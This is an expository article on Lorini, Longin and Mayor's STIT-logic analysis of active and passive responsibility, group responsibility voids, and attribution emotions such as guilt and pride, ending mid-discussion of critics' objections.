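# Emiliano Lorini's logical analysis of responsibility attribution

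## Responsibility attribution and the logic of "seeing to it that"

Responsibility attribution means judging, after people have made their choices, who is responsible for an outcome. In *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* (*Journal of Logic and Computation*, 2014), Emiliano Lorini, Dominique Longin and Eunate Mayor use a logic of action and knowledge to analyse when an individual or a group is responsible for something, and how guilt, pride, moral approval and moral disapproval depend on that responsibility. The article also introduced a distinction that later work on responsibility in computer science has kept, between active responsibility (making an outcome happen) and passive responsibility (letting it happen).

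### The article and where it came from

Lorini is a logician employed by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, at the Institut de Recherche en Informatique de Toulouse (IRIT), a computer science institute. Lorini's *Curriculum vitae* (2023) lists a doctorate in cognitive science, master's degrees in cognitive science and computer science, and a 2014 CNRS bronze medal for research in artificial intelligence. The article shows a similar mix of fields, taking its subject largely from the psychology of emotion and its method from mathematical logic. Longin, a CNRS researcher, and Mayor, a postdoctoral researcher, worked in the same Toulouse team, according to *Partners*, the staff list of EmoTES, the project that produced the article.

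EmoTES ran for 24 months from early 2012, under Lorini's direction, with 200,000 euros from the French National Research Agency. It was about what Lorini calls strategic emotions, such as guilt, remorse, envy and anger when they arise in situations where the value of one person's choice depends on what other people choose. Lorini's summary for the agency, *Emotions in social interaction*, describes a plan to use psychology to identify the principles by which people ascribe these emotions to one another, and logic to define the emotions' structure precisely. The team would then compare the psychological and logical results, and use the logical model to build artificial agents that reason about such emotions. The 2014 article carries out the logical part of this plan for attribution emotions, which depend on judging somebody responsible.

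The article is about how agents ascribe responsibility for the consequences of actions, "either to themselves or to other agents". Guilt and pride involve ascribing responsibility to oneself, while moral approval and disapproval involve ascribing it to others. Half of the article covers individuals and their emotions, and the other half covers collective responsibility and collective guilt. Because what the person judging knows matters in both halves, the article distinguishes knowledge before one's own choice, knowledge after it, and knowledge once everyone's choices are public.

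### Which responsibility

A formal definition has to separate several senses of the word "responsible". If somebody says at the start of a shift that the plant operator is responsible for the level in a storage tank, they mean that the operator has a task, or a duty to see to it that the level stays where it should. This responsibility is forward-looking. If the tank overflows and somebody says that the operator is responsible for the spill, the responsibility is backward-looking, because it concerns the part the operator played in an event that has already happened. Either kind can occur without the other, since a conscientious operator may have had the duty and played no part in the spill, while a visitor with no duties may have opened the valve.

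Responsibility attribution is backward-looking. Responsibility anticipation means judging, before a choice, what responsibility might later be attributed for it. An agent can anticipate responsibility without having a duty, although the two are easy to confuse.

A second distinction separates causal responsibility from moral and legal responsibility. In *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf*, De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues (2025) define causal responsibility as an agent's having caused a state of affairs by making a certain choice. They treat it as a necessary condition for moral and legal responsibility. It is not sufficient, since an operator misled by a faulty gauge may open a valve and cause a spill without deserving blame. The philosopher Peter French illustrated the distinction with a sentence about the murderer Charles Manson, which is analysed in *Individual and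 Collective Responsibility*. French held that one could consistently say that Manson is to blame for the killings, that he "cannot be blamed", and that we do blame him. The first claim is purely causal, the second concerns whether blame is warranted, and the third describes how people actually respond.

It is less clear whether causal responsibility is always necessary, at least in law. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence without having made any choice that caused the harm. The condition fits moral blame better, and the emotions discussed in the 2014 article involve moral judgement.

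Blame also depends on what the agent knew and wanted. The logician Jan Broersen divides responsibility into causal, informational and motivational categories. Ramírez Abarca (2023) models these in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* with separate components for agency, knowledge and intention. Lorini, Longin and Mayor start from a logic of action, which covers the causal category, and add knowledge operators, which cover the informational one. The rest of this section concerns the causal category.

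### Moments, histories and choices

STIT logic is a family of formal logics built on the phrase "the agent sees to it that". Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff proposed in 1988 that all sentences about action could take this form. With Ming Xu, they developed the idea in *Facing the Future* (2001), and John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, from the same year, extended it from individuals to groups. Belnap and colleagues had also treated joint agency, but Horty's version is the most established, as Ciuni and Lorini (2018) note in *Comparing semantics for temporal STIT logic*.

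The basic logic has no names for actions, such as a symbol for "closing the valve". It describes an action only by what the action leaves possible, so it needs a way to represent time.

The logic of "seeing to it that" represents time as a tree of moments, which branches towards the future because at many moments more than one thing can happen next. A history is a single unbroken path through the tree, representing one complete way events could unfold. Many histories usually pass through the same moment and separate later.

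An agent's choices at a moment partition the histories passing through that moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice. Lorini and Sartor (2014), in *A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence*, give an example with four histories, h₁ to h₄, passing through one moment. The agent has two choices, {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. Taking the first rules out h₃ and h₄ but does not determine whether h₁ or h₂ comes about. That may depend on other agents, on chance, or on what the same agent does later.

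A sentence about the outcome of a choice may therefore have no truth value at a moment alone. If the tank overflows on one history but not on another, "the tank overflows" is true only relative to the first. STIT logicians therefore evaluate sentences at a pair m/h, a moment together with a history through it. Lorini's papers usually speak of possible worlds instead, but each world corresponds to exactly one such pair, so the difference matters little.

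One constraint, the independence of agents, links the choices of different agents. Any combination of simultaneous choices, one for each agent, must have at least one history in common. In their 2009 conference paper *A Logic for Reasoning about Counterfactual Emotions*, Lorini and Schwarzentruber explain this as the requirement that agents can never lose choices because of the choices others make. The constraint limits how one may describe a situation. If two people sit before one apple, "reaches for the apple" can be an option for both at the same moment, but "eats the whole apple" cannot, since no history contains both of them eating it.

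Independence applies only to simultaneous choices, so one agent's choice can restrict what another can choose later. Lorini and Sartor imagine an apple, a banana and a pear on a table, and a second agent who likes them in that order. If the first agent eats the apple, the second can then choose only between the banana and the pear, and will rationally take the banana. The first agent has influenced the second by changing the options, without violating independence.

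### The operators □, [i] and [J]

The truth conditions below for the three main expressions are reconstructed from Lorini's papers with Schwarzentruber and with Ciuni, and are stated in terms of moments and histories. The notation of the 2014 article may differ. Let φ be any statement, and let Choiceᵢ(m/h) be the set of histories that agent i's choice at moment m leaves possible when h is the actual history. The sign ⊨ means that the statement on its right is true at the moment-history pair on its left.

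The first expression, □φ, means that φ is settled: true whatever anyone now chooses.

m/h ⊨ □φ if and only if m/h′ ⊨ φ for every history h′ through m.

The second, [i]φ, means that agent i's choice guarantees φ, whatever the other agents do.

m/h ⊨ [i]φ if and only if m/h′ ⊨ φ for every history h′ in Choiceᵢ(m/h).

The third, [J]φ, means that group J's joint choice guarantees φ, whatever the agents outside the group do. A joint choice is what remains possible once every member has chosen, so it is the intersection of the members' individual choices.

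m/h ⊨ [J]φ if and only if m/h′ ⊨ φ for every history h′ that lies in Choiceᵢ(m/h) for all i in J.

These are one definition applied to groups of different sizes. For a group with one member, [J] is [i]. For a group with no members, nobody's choice narrows down the possibilities, so [J] is □ ("necessarily"), which Lorini and Schwarzentruber write as [∅], using the symbol for the empty set.

The actual history belongs to the choice the agent makes, so [i]φ implies φ. For example, nobody sees to it that a tank is empty if the tank is full. Adding members to a group never enlarges the set of remaining histories, so a larger group guarantees everything that any group within it guarantees. In particular, □φ implies [i]φ, and [i]φ implies [J]φ whenever i belongs to J.

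The operators describe the choice an agent actually makes. Adding ◇ ("possibly") in front of them expresses ability. The symbol is short for ¬□¬, where ¬ means "not". The formula ◇[i]φ is true when i has an available choice that would guarantee φ. If one agent can guarantee φ, no other agent can guarantee ¬φ at the same moment. Otherwise, by independence, some history would belong to both choices, and φ would be both true and false on that history.

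Including operators for all groups makes Horty's logic undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every formula, whether some model makes it true. Lorini and Schwarzentruber avoided this problem in 2009 by restricting the language so that [J] applies only to statements that do not themselves contain such operators. Checking whether a formula of this restricted language can be true is NP-complete, like many familiar puzzles and scheduling problems. Adding knowledge makes the check PSPACE-complete when there are two or more agents, and computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder. Lorini, Longin and Mayor return to decidability for their own logic, which includes more kinds of knowledge.

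### Two valves and a tank

Suppose two plant operators, A and B, each control one valve on a line that feeds a tank. Each can close their valve or leave it open. They choose at the same time, and the tank overflows only if both leave their valves open. If nothing else affects the result, there are four histories.

| | B closes | B leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **A closes** | h₁: no overflow | h₂: no overflow |
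| **A leaves open** | h₃: no overflow | h₄: overflow |

The rows are A's choices, {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}, and the columns are B's, {h₁, h₃} and {h₂, h₄}. Every row shares a history with every column, as independence requires.

Suppose that both leave their valves open, so that h₄ is the actual history, and write o for "the tank overflows".

- □o is false. Other histories run through the same moment, and on h₁, for example, the tank does not overflow.
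- [A]o is false. A's choice leaves h₃ and h₄ possible, and on h₃ B closes the other valve in time.
- [B]o is false for the matching reason: B's choice leaves h₂ possible.
- [{A, B}]o is true. The only history in both A's row and B's column is h₄, and there the tank overflows.

The two operators together guarantee the overflow, but neither guarantees it alone. By contrast, if A closes the valve and B does not, the actual history is h₂ and [A]¬o is true, meaning that A alone has ensured that the tank will not overflow. On h₁, where both close the valve, each guarantees this separately. Before the choice, both ◇[A]¬o and ◇[B]¬o therefore hold, and by independence neither operator could have brought about an overflow alone.

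Some cases with two agents work differently. In Lorini and Schwarzentruber's own example, two people look after a plant that dies if both of them water it or if neither does. Neither person can guarantee by their own choice that the plant will live or that it will die, because the outcome depends on both choices.

The tank example shows two problems with defining responsibility for φ simply as [i]φ. One appears when we change the story so that a main has burst and the tank will overflow on all four histories. Then □o is true, and therefore so is [A]o, even on a history where A closes the valve. Lorini and Sartor object more generally that on this reading of "seeing to it", named after the logician Brian Chellas, an agent brings about every logical truth. Active responsibility avoids this by requiring that the outcome was not already settled, a condition that Horty and Belnap had built into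 an operator in *The deliberative stit* (1995).

The other fault appears in the original story, at h₄. Neither [A]o nor [B]o is true there, so under the simple definition neither operator would be responsible for the overflow, even though either could have prevented it by closing a valve. Passive responsibility is meant for such cases.

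## Making something happen and letting it happen, alone or in a group

An agent is actively responsible for φ if the agent's choice guaranteed φ and φ was not already settled. An agent is passively responsible for φ if φ came about and the agent could have prevented it, given what the others did. Write Agt for the set of all agents, Agt∖{i} for everyone except i, and ∧ for "and". Then:

- i is actively responsible for φ: [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ
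- i is passively responsible for φ: φ ∧ ¬[Agt∖{i}]φ

These formulas are reconstructed from *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024), in which De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues credit the distinction to the 2014 article. They equate active responsibility with Horty and Belnap's deliberative "seeing to it that", and passive responsibility with an operator that Lorini and Schwarzentruber had devised to analyse regret.

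### Reading the formulas

The active formula need not add that φ happened, since [i]φ implies φ. The condition ¬□φ excludes cases like the burst main.

The passive formula requires φ to be true because nobody can have let something happen that did not happen. The condition ¬[Agt∖{i}]φ means that the choices of all the other agents did not by themselves guarantee φ. The formula needs no separate clause to rule out outcomes that were already settled, because if □φ is true, the others' choices also guarantee φ and the condition fails.

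The reading "i could have prevented φ" depends on an assumption about chance. Suppose that operator A is the only agent, and that a random pressure surge makes the tank overflow whatever A does. Even when the surge occurs, another history through the same moment has no surge and no overflow, so the formula would wrongly count A as able to have prevented the spill. Lorini and Schwarzentruber exclude such cases by requiring that the choices of all agents together leave exactly one history. The surge can still be represented by adding nature as an agent. With nature's "choice" held fixed, the tank overflows whatever A does, so A is not responsible. De Giacomo and colleagues likewise let the environment make choices, in an example about a robot that looks after a plant. If the robot does not water the plant and no rain falls, the plant dies. Watering would have saved it, so the robot is passively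 responsible, though they call this responsibility only "in a minimal sense".

Lorini and Schwarzentruber published the full version of their theory in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2011. In their analysis, an agent regrets φ only if it wants φ to be false and knows that it could have prevented φ. They use the example of rock, paper, scissors. A player who shows rock against paper loses, and could have prevented the loss by showing scissors. The player is passively responsible for losing but not actively responsible, since rock would have won against scissors. Whether an agent could have prevented an outcome depends on what the others actually chose. Logics that describe only what agents are able to do cannot express this, which is one reason for using STIT logic here.

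Responsibility of either kind also depends on how the outcome is described. In their 2009 paper, Lorini and Schwarzentruber list as valid the principle that anyone who could have prevented φ and ψ together could have prevented each separately, but their definition does not support it. An operator who could have prevented the tank from overflowing could also have prevented the conjunction "the tank overflows and 7 is prime", but could not have prevented 7 from being prime. It follows only that the agent could have prevented at least one of the two. The same is true of active responsibility, since a conjunction is unsettled if either of its parts is.

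### Neither kind implies the other

In the original tank example, where both operators leave their valves open, A is not actively responsible for the overflow, since [A]o is false. But A is passively responsible, because [B]o is false too. The same is true of B.

Under a different rule, both operators must close their valves to stop the overflow. If both leave them open again, A is actively responsible, because A's choice guarantees the overflow and the overflow was not settled (on h₁ both close their valves and the tank does not overflow). But A is not passively responsible, because B's open valve also guarantees the overflow and A could have done nothing about that. B is not passively responsible either. If instead A leaves a valve open and B closes the other, A is both actively and passively responsible, and B is neither.

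These verdicts mirror each other because, with two agents, "everyone except B" is A. Suppose that φ is true and was not settled. Then A is actively responsible when [A]φ is true, and B is passively responsible when [A]φ is false, so one of these two attributions must hold.

The terms "active" and "passive" can mislead, because they do not correspond to acting and doing nothing. Under the changed rule, each operator is actively responsible for the overflow by leaving a valve alone. In Lorini and Schwarzentruber's example of a plant that dies if two people both water it, each person is passively responsible for its death, although both watered it. Ramírez Abarca describes passive responsibility as omission, which fits the original tank example better than the overwatered plant.

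### From individuals to groups

To apply the definitions to a group J, replace i with J:

- J is actively responsible for φ: [J]φ ∧ ¬□φ
- J is passively responsible for φ: φ ∧ ¬[Agt∖J]φ

If an outcome is true and unsettled, any group J is actively responsible for it exactly when the people outside J, taken together, are not passively responsible for it.

Adding members to a group never removes its responsibility, because a larger group guarantees at least as much and leaves fewer people outside whose choices might have forced the outcome. Awkwardly, if A and B are responsible for the overflow, then so is the group of A, B and an accountant at head office who has no access to the valves. We can therefore infer little about any particular member from a group's responsibility. The group of all agents is responsible, in both senses, for everything that is true and was not settled.

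The formulas can also be applied to any set of people as a group, even if they have never met. Khaitovich (2023), in *Fixing Group STIT*, objects that not every set of agents is a collective, just as not every combination of individual actions is a collective act. Streit, in *Responsibility in NonProbabilistic STIT*, interprets such formulas more modestly. On this reading, a group can play a role in producing an outcome and can have alternatives, which is enough to ascribe to it whatever STIT logic ascribes to individuals. This leaves open whether groups are responsible in any fuller sense.

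### The committee that nobody can blame

A committee has three members, and a measure passes if at least two vote for it. All three vote yes. The proposition p is "the measure passes".

Member 1 is not actively responsible for p, since the measure would have failed if the other two had voted no. Nor is member 1 passively responsible, since the other two votes were enough. The same is true of members 2 and 3. But members 1 and 2 together guaranteed p, and p was not settled, so the pair is actively responsible. The pair is also passively responsible, because member 3's vote alone did not guarantee p and so members 1 and 2 could have prevented it. The same is true of every other pair.

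A responsibility void occurs when a group produces an outcome but no single member counts as responsible for it. This requires at least three agents. With only two, A and B, the mirror relation implies that if B is not passively responsible for an unsettled outcome, then A is actively responsible for it.

The void looks stranger beside a closer vote. Suppose that member 3 votes no and the measure passes 2 to 1.

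| Who | Vote of 3 to 0 | Vote of 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One member who voted yes | neither | passive only |
| The member who voted no | (none) | neither |
| Two members who voted yes | both | both |
| One yes voter and the no voter | (none) | passive only |
| The whole committee | both | both |

In the closer vote, members 1 and 2 are each passively responsible, because either could have stopped the measure. If member 3 switches to yes, none of the three is individually responsible. More support for the measure therefore leaves fewer individuals responsible for it. A committee could protect its members from blame by voting unanimously, which is a poor result for a theory of responsibility.

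### When people choose in turn

The committee members vote at the same time, but many decisions are made in sequence. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, defines two kinds of responsibility for games in which agents move one after another along the branches of a tree. An agent is counterfactually responsible for φ if φ is true at the end and the agent at some point had a strategy that would have guaranteed ¬φ whatever the others did later. An agent is responsible for seeing to φ if the agent could guarantee φ from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that removed the last chance of avoiding φ.

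Shi adds the requirement of a lasting ability because making the decisive move is not enough to establish responsibility. A doctor might leave a patient in mortal danger untreated for six days and then cure them on the seventh. The treatment ensures the recovery, but the patient could have died at any time before it, and Shi does not think the doctor deserves praise for seeing to the recovery.

Shi's main example is the procedure for executive clemency in Montana as it stood in 2014. A prisoner goes free only if a state board recommends clemency and the governor then grants it. If the board and the governor chose at the same time and both refused, the case would be like the tank under the changed rule, and each would be actively responsible for the prisoner staying in prison. But the board decides first, and if it refuses, the governor has no choice to make, so Shi holds only the board responsible.

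These two kinds of responsibility do not cover some cases, such as when the committee's members vote in turn and all vote yes. Member 1 cannot block the measure alone, and neither can member 2, since member 3 could still cast the second yes vote. By the time member 3 votes, the measure has already passed. No member could guarantee from the start that it would pass, so nobody is responsible for its passing in either of Shi's senses.

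Shi's answer is higher-order responsibility, which is responsibility for a fact about responsibility. If member 1 had voted no, either the measure would have failed or somebody would have been counterfactually responsible for its passing. The same is true of member 2, once member 1 has voted yes. So members 1 and 2 are each counterfactually responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the measure. Shi proves that no gap remains at sufficiently high orders.

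This closes the gap only in a limited sense. Members 1 and 2 are answerable for the lack of a responsible person, but someone harmed by the measure presumably wants to know who is answerable for the measure itself.

Hiller, Israel and Heitzig (2021), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Formalized Responsibility Ascription*, drop the all-or-nothing test. They score each member's decision between 0 and 1, according to how much it raised the probability of a bad outcome, and combine these scores into one for the group. They regard raising the probability of harm as a ground for responsibility separate from causing the harm. They suggest using such scores to check automated systems for responsibility voids in advance. But the desirable axioms that set a minimum for individual scores conflict with those that set a maximum, so they end up with two measures, one for each set of axioms.

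### Is a guarantee too much to ask?

Voids arise partly because active responsibility sets such a high standard. Canavotto (2020) makes this point in *Where Responsibility Takes You*, in work developed with Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets, and argues that STIT logic has difficulty when agents do not act independently of one another. If somebody else could have interfered with an action, the action did not guarantee its result, even if nobody interfered.

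With a third person at the tank, this problem can clear the two people who let the water in and leave only a bystander responsible. Under the changed rule, one open valve is still enough for an overflow, but C now has an emergency drain that would prevent it. A and B both leave their valves open, and C does not use the drain. A is no longer actively responsible, because C might have opened the drain. A is not passively responsible either, because B's open valve and C's inaction were enough for an overflow. The same holds for B. Only C is individually responsible, and only passively.

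Baltag, Canavotto and Smets respond by adding types of action to the logic, and a relation specifying which types oppose which others. This lets them describe an action's expected result, which is roughly what it brings about if nothing opposes it. They combine this with two tests of causation from the legal literature. An action passes the but-for test if the outcome would not have occurred without it. It passes the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test if some set of conditions actually present was enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without that action.

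The but-for test is close to passive responsibility and fails in the same cases. If A had closed the valve, the tank would still have overflowed because of B. The NESS test handles this case better. A's open valve and C's inaction were together enough for the overflow, while C's inaction alone was not, so A passes the test, and so does B.

The operators already introduced can approximate the NESS test without any action types. Agent i passes if there is some group J, with i as a member, for which the following is true:

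[J]φ ∧ ¬[J∖{i}]φ

The test is whether J guarantees φ but J without i does not. If J contains only i, this is the formula for active responsibility. If J contains everyone, it amounts to passive responsibility, assuming that all choices together leave one history. The committee falls between these extremes, because each member's vote makes a difference when added to exactly one other yes vote.

On this broader test, a void cannot occur. If φ is true and unsettled, the empty group does not guarantee it, but the group of all agents does. As agents join the empty group one at a time, some agent's addition must therefore produce the guarantee, and that agent meets the test. A committee member who votes no does not meet it, since a no vote never helps to guarantee that a measure passes.

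One limitation of the test is that its formula refers only to choices and the outcome, not to how the choices led to the outcome. B therefore passes even if the water from A's valve fills the tank before any water from B's valve arrives. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, Parker, Grandi and Lorini later added a contributive kind of responsibility to the active and passive kinds.

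### What group operators cost

Expressing passive responsibility, even for a single agent i, requires an operator for "everyone except i", which makes the logic much harder to reason with. Herzig and Schwarzentruber (2008), in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency*, compare STIT logic with and without groups. With operators only for individuals, the logic is decidable. Checking whether a formula can be true is NP-complete for one agent. For two or more it is NEXPTIME-complete, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the formula's length. With operators for all groups and three or more agents, the logic is undecidable, and no finite list of axiom schemas, used with the standard rules of inference, can produce all the valid formulas.

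The proof treats the agents' choices as positions in a grid with one dimension for each agent. If everyone except i keeps their choice fixed, the possible positions form a straight line in i's direction, and "everyone except i guarantees φ" means that φ is true at every point on that line. Logicians already knew that the logic of such lines is undecidable in three or more dimensions, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber show that group STIT logic contains it. They also show that operators for smaller groups reduce to chains of these "everyone except" operators. With three agents, for example, [{1}]φ is equivalent to [{1, 3}][{1, 2}]φ.

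Recognising fewer groups can restore decidability. Herzig and Schwarzentruber report that the problem becomes NP-complete if the permitted groups form a chain, each containing the one before. Khaitovich notes that the logic is decidable and finitely axiomatisable if the collection of groups is small enough, which fits the philosophical objection that not every set of people is a collective. But this approach helps little with passive responsibility, because judging each of three agents requires all three "everyone except" operators, and those operators cause the undecidability.

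Lorini and Schwarzentruber's restricted language keeps all the groups but never nests one group operator inside another. A review of their 2011 article notes that the language is also finitely axiomatisable. It can express that A could have prevented the overflow, but not that A could have prevented B from being responsible for it, so it cannot express Shi's higher-order responsibility.

*A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* studies the same problem for a richer logic, which adds three types of knowledge and common knowledge to STIT. If the language allowed unrestricted group operators and three or more agents, it would be undecidable, because group STIT already is. A decidable version therefore has to limit either the formulas or the situations they describe.

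## What agents know, and guilt, pride, approval and disapproval

An operator can be responsible for an overflow without knowing it, but is unlikely to feel guilty before finding out. To connect responsibility with emotion, *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution* therefore adds logical operators for what agents know at each stage of a decision.

### Three stages of knowledge

Logicians usually say that agent i knows φ if φ is true in every situation that i cannot distinguish from the actual one, where a situation is a moment together with a history. The 2014 article starts with one indistinguishability relation for each agent and narrows it twice. The definitions below follow the description by Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) in *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, with superscripts replacing the 2014 article's symbols.

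- Ex ante, Kᵢᵃⁿᵗᵉφ: φ is true in every situation that i cannot rule out before choosing.
- Ex interim, Kᵢⁱⁿᵗφ: φ is true in every one of those situations that also belongs to i's actual choice.
- Ex post, Kᵢᵖᵒˢᵗφ: φ is true in every one of those situations that also belongs to everyone's actual joint choice.

At each step, the agent considers fewer situations possible, so it never loses knowledge between stages. The three stages come from epistemic game theory, which studies what players know and believe about one another.

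In the original tank example, the tank overflows only if both operators leave their valves open, and both do. Suppose A understands the equipment but has no advance information about B.

| Stage | Histories A cannot rule out | What A knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Closing the valve would prevent an overflow |
| Ex interim | h₃, h₄ | The tank will overflow if B's valve is open too |
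| Ex post | h₄ | The tank overflows, and A could have prevented it |

A is passively responsible for the overflow and learns this only at the last stage. Under the changed rule, where one open valve is enough to cause an overflow, A is actively responsible and knows it ex interim, before learning anything about B.

This difference holds in general. Suppose i has no advance information about the others and knows ex interim that it is passively responsible for φ. Then φ must be true on every history that i's choice leaves open, so i's choice guarantees φ and i is also actively responsible. An agent who is only passively responsible can therefore find out only after the others have chosen.

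### From responsibility to emotion

These emotions also involve a moral judgement about the outcome. *The face of emotions* (Guiraud, Longin and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper that Lorini co-wrote, represents this judgement with an operator Idealᵢφ, which means that agent i thinks φ ought to be true and demands of itself that it promote φ. The paper suggests that such ideals are often social norms that a person has adopted. For example, someone who believes that Italy obliges its citizens to pay taxes, and who identifies as an Italian citizen, comes to demand of themselves that they pay taxes.

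Combining this operator with knowledge of responsibility gives the four attribution emotions. The definitions in the table are a reconstruction from the 2011 paper and the 2014 abstract, so the article's own formulas may differ in detail.

| | i thinks φ ought to be true | i thinks φ ought to be false |
|---|---|---|
| **i knows that i is responsible for φ** | pride | guilt |
| **i knows that j is responsible for φ** | moral approval of j | moral disapproval of j |

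Agent i feels guilt about φ when i knows that i is responsible for φ and φ goes against i's ideals, which is written KᵢRespᵢφ ∧ Idealᵢ¬φ. In the 2011 paper, Respᵢφ stands for passive responsibility, but active responsibility works equally well. Replacing the ideal with a goal turns guilt into regret, so an operator who wanted the tank to overflow but thinks it was wrong feels guilt without regret. Since Guiraud and colleagues require each agent's ideals to be consistent, nobody can feel both pride and guilt about the same outcome under the same description. Approval and disapproval depend on the ideals of the person judging, so A may disapprove of B for something B is proud of.

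The 2011 definitions of approval and disapproval do not mention responsibility. An agent disapproves of φ if they believe φ is true and think it ought not to be, so someone could disapprove of a drought. Adding the condition that agent j is responsible for φ turns this into disapproval of j. This is still milder than anger at j. Dastani (2020), writing with Lorini, argues that a formal account of anger at others must also include their intentions, their control over what happened and their blameworthiness.

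The 2011 paper also uses belief where the table uses knowledge. Knowledge implies truth, so under the table's definition only people who are responsible can feel guilty. A driver who wrongly believes they caused an accident would feel no guilt, but actual drivers do feel guilty in such cases. Belief is therefore better for predicting what people feel, while knowledge is better for identifying when the feeling has a basis in fact.

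These definitions cover only the mental states behind an emotion, which Guiraud and colleagues call its cognitive structure. They leave out bodily feeling and intensity.

### Guilt in hindsight

Once B's choice is public, A meets the definition of guilt, provided A thinks the overflow was bad. A did not know about this responsibility when choosing, but the guilt still seems appropriate because A had an option that A knew would prevent an overflow whatever B did.

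Ramírez Abarca and Broersen give a harder case, inspired by a *Mission: Impossible* film. Terrorists have planted two bombs, L and B. Each has a red wire, a green wire and a detonator with a fail-safe mechanism. For each bomb, the red wire is safe to cut if that bomb's mechanism is active, and the green wire is the safe one if only the other bomb's mechanism is active. If neither mechanism is active, both bombs explode. Ethan goes to find the detonators, and then Luther and Benji must cut wires at the same moment, Luther on L and Benji on B. They lose contact, and Ethan reaches only the detonator for B.

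In the first version, neither Luther nor Benji knows what Ethan did. Red is statistically the better choice, so both cut red, and L explodes. In the second version, Luther has found out what Ethan did, is secretly working for the terrorists, and cuts red to set off L. The choices and the outcome are the same in both versions.

Suppose in the first version somebody later tells Luther which detonator Ethan had reached. Luther then knows that cutting the green wire would have saved the building, so he counts as guilty under the definition. He may well wish he had cut it, but it is hard to see what he should reproach himself for. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019) starts from the principle that would excuse him, namely that doctors ought to stop a patient's bleeding but have an excuse for failing if they do not know how.

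A stricter condition than hindsight would count guilt as apt only if the agent had an option that it would have known to prevent the harm, ◇Kᵢⁱⁿᵗ[i]¬φ. This excuses Luther but not A. However, it also excuses a committee member who votes for an unjust measure that passes 2 to 1, because the other two could have passed it together and so the member could not guarantee its defeat. Guilt still seems apt, because the member knew that a no vote could only hurt the measure's chances.

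A test based on probability handles these cases better. Streit points out that asking what an agent could have prevented "given what the others did" suits agents who know what the others will do. For agents who don't know, Streit thinks it is more appropriate to ask whether they had another option that made the outcome less likely. If we calculate the probabilities from what each agent knew, A and the committee member both had such an option, but Luther did not, because red was already the better bet.

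Even this test needs an exception for people who could easily have found out more. Central European University's notice *New paper in Scientific Reports* (2024) summarises research on the complaint "you should have checked!". According to this research, people assign responsibility by imagining which other intentions would have led to a better outcome, and one of these may be the intention to find something out. Luther's ignorance would be a poor excuse if he had a working radio and did not bother to call Ethan.

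### Collective guilt

For groups, the 2014 article uses common knowledge. A statement is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This means the statement must be true in every situation reachable by a chain of steps, each leading to a situation that some member cannot distinguish from the last. Like individual knowledge, common knowledge has a version for each stage.

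A group J feels collective guilt about φ if it is common knowledge in J, ex post, that J is responsible for φ and that every member thinks φ ought to be false. This definition is also a reconstruction, extending the one for individual guilt. Suppose A and B cannot see the tank, and a supervisor privately tells each of them that both valves were open and the tank overflowed. Each knows that the pair is responsible, but A doesn't know whether B has been told. They therefore have no common knowledge, and feel no collective guilt, until the supervisor tells them together.

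On this definition, a group can feel guilt when none of its members does. After a vote of 3 to 0, no committee member is individually responsible for the measure, so none can feel individual guilt about it. But the committee is responsible, and it will feel collective guilt if its members come to regard the measure as wrong and this becomes common knowledge. The responsibility void thus has an emotional counterpart, which counts in the definition's favour.

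The definition of group guilt has the same weakness as the formula for group responsibility. If the accountant at head office joins the call with the supervisor and deplores the overflow, then A, B and the accountant form a guilty group. The formula also concerns only causal responsibility, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) describes collective responsibility as usually involving blameworthiness too.

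The philosopher Margaret Gilbert, whose work the article cites, would exclude the accountant. For Gilbert, people form a collective through a joint commitment to do or believe something as a body. None of them can cancel the commitment alone, and each owes it to the others to act accordingly. A group feels guilt when its members are jointly committed to feeling guilt as a body about what the group did. Such a commitment can bind a member who privately thinks the measure was fine. Under the common-knowledge definition, a single member who feels no guilt prevents collective guilt. Gilbert also leaves open whether any particular member is personally to blame.

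Gilbert answers the obvious objection that groups do not feel pangs of guilt by saying that pangs may not be essential to guilt even in individuals. Lorini and co-authors can hardly disagree with her, since they define emotions by their cognitive structure alone.

Individualists reply that only people feel guilt, though they can feel it as members, about something "we" did. Yang, in *How Is Vicarious Feeling Possible?* (2020), argues that guilt is inherently tied to personal responsibility, so members feel a vicarious emotion about harm their group has done. An individualist could accept the common-knowledge definition as an account of what the members know about one another, but deny that it describes a further feeling that the committee itself has. Gilbert's view is harder to reinterpret this way, because a joint commitment is not a sum of personal ones.

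### Do people always know what they are doing?

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen make three criticisms of the article's knowledge operators. The first is that ex ante knowledge can depend on the choice that follows it. Suppose A is about to close the valve and already knows this. Then A knows ex ante that the tank will not overflow. If A had instead left the valve open, A would not have known this, because the tank might have overflowed. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think that ex ante knowledge should be the same whichever option the agent takes. Lorini, Longin and Mayor explicitly allow agents to rule out some of their own options in advance, and people do often know what they are about to do. But comparing an agent's options given what the agent knew requires that knowledge to stay fixed across them, so the critics have the stronger argument here.

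Their second criticism is that, in the article's logic, agents always know ex interim which action they are performing. If Ethan cannot tell the two detonators apart and activates the mechanism for B, the logic still implies that he knows he chose B's mechanism and not L's, so he cannot offer his confusion as an excuse.

Game theorists assume that players know their own actions because players choose by comparing what their options would lead to, which requires telling the options apart. If two buttons feel identical in the dark, a player has one option, "press a button", and does not know what it will do. Similarly, Ethan knows that he is activating the mechanism in his hand, but not which bomb it belongs to. He still has an excuse, which is that he does not know the consequences of his action.

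This defence works only if agents can be ignorant of consequences, and the third criticism casts doubt on that. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen observe that the article's logic makes the following formula valid:

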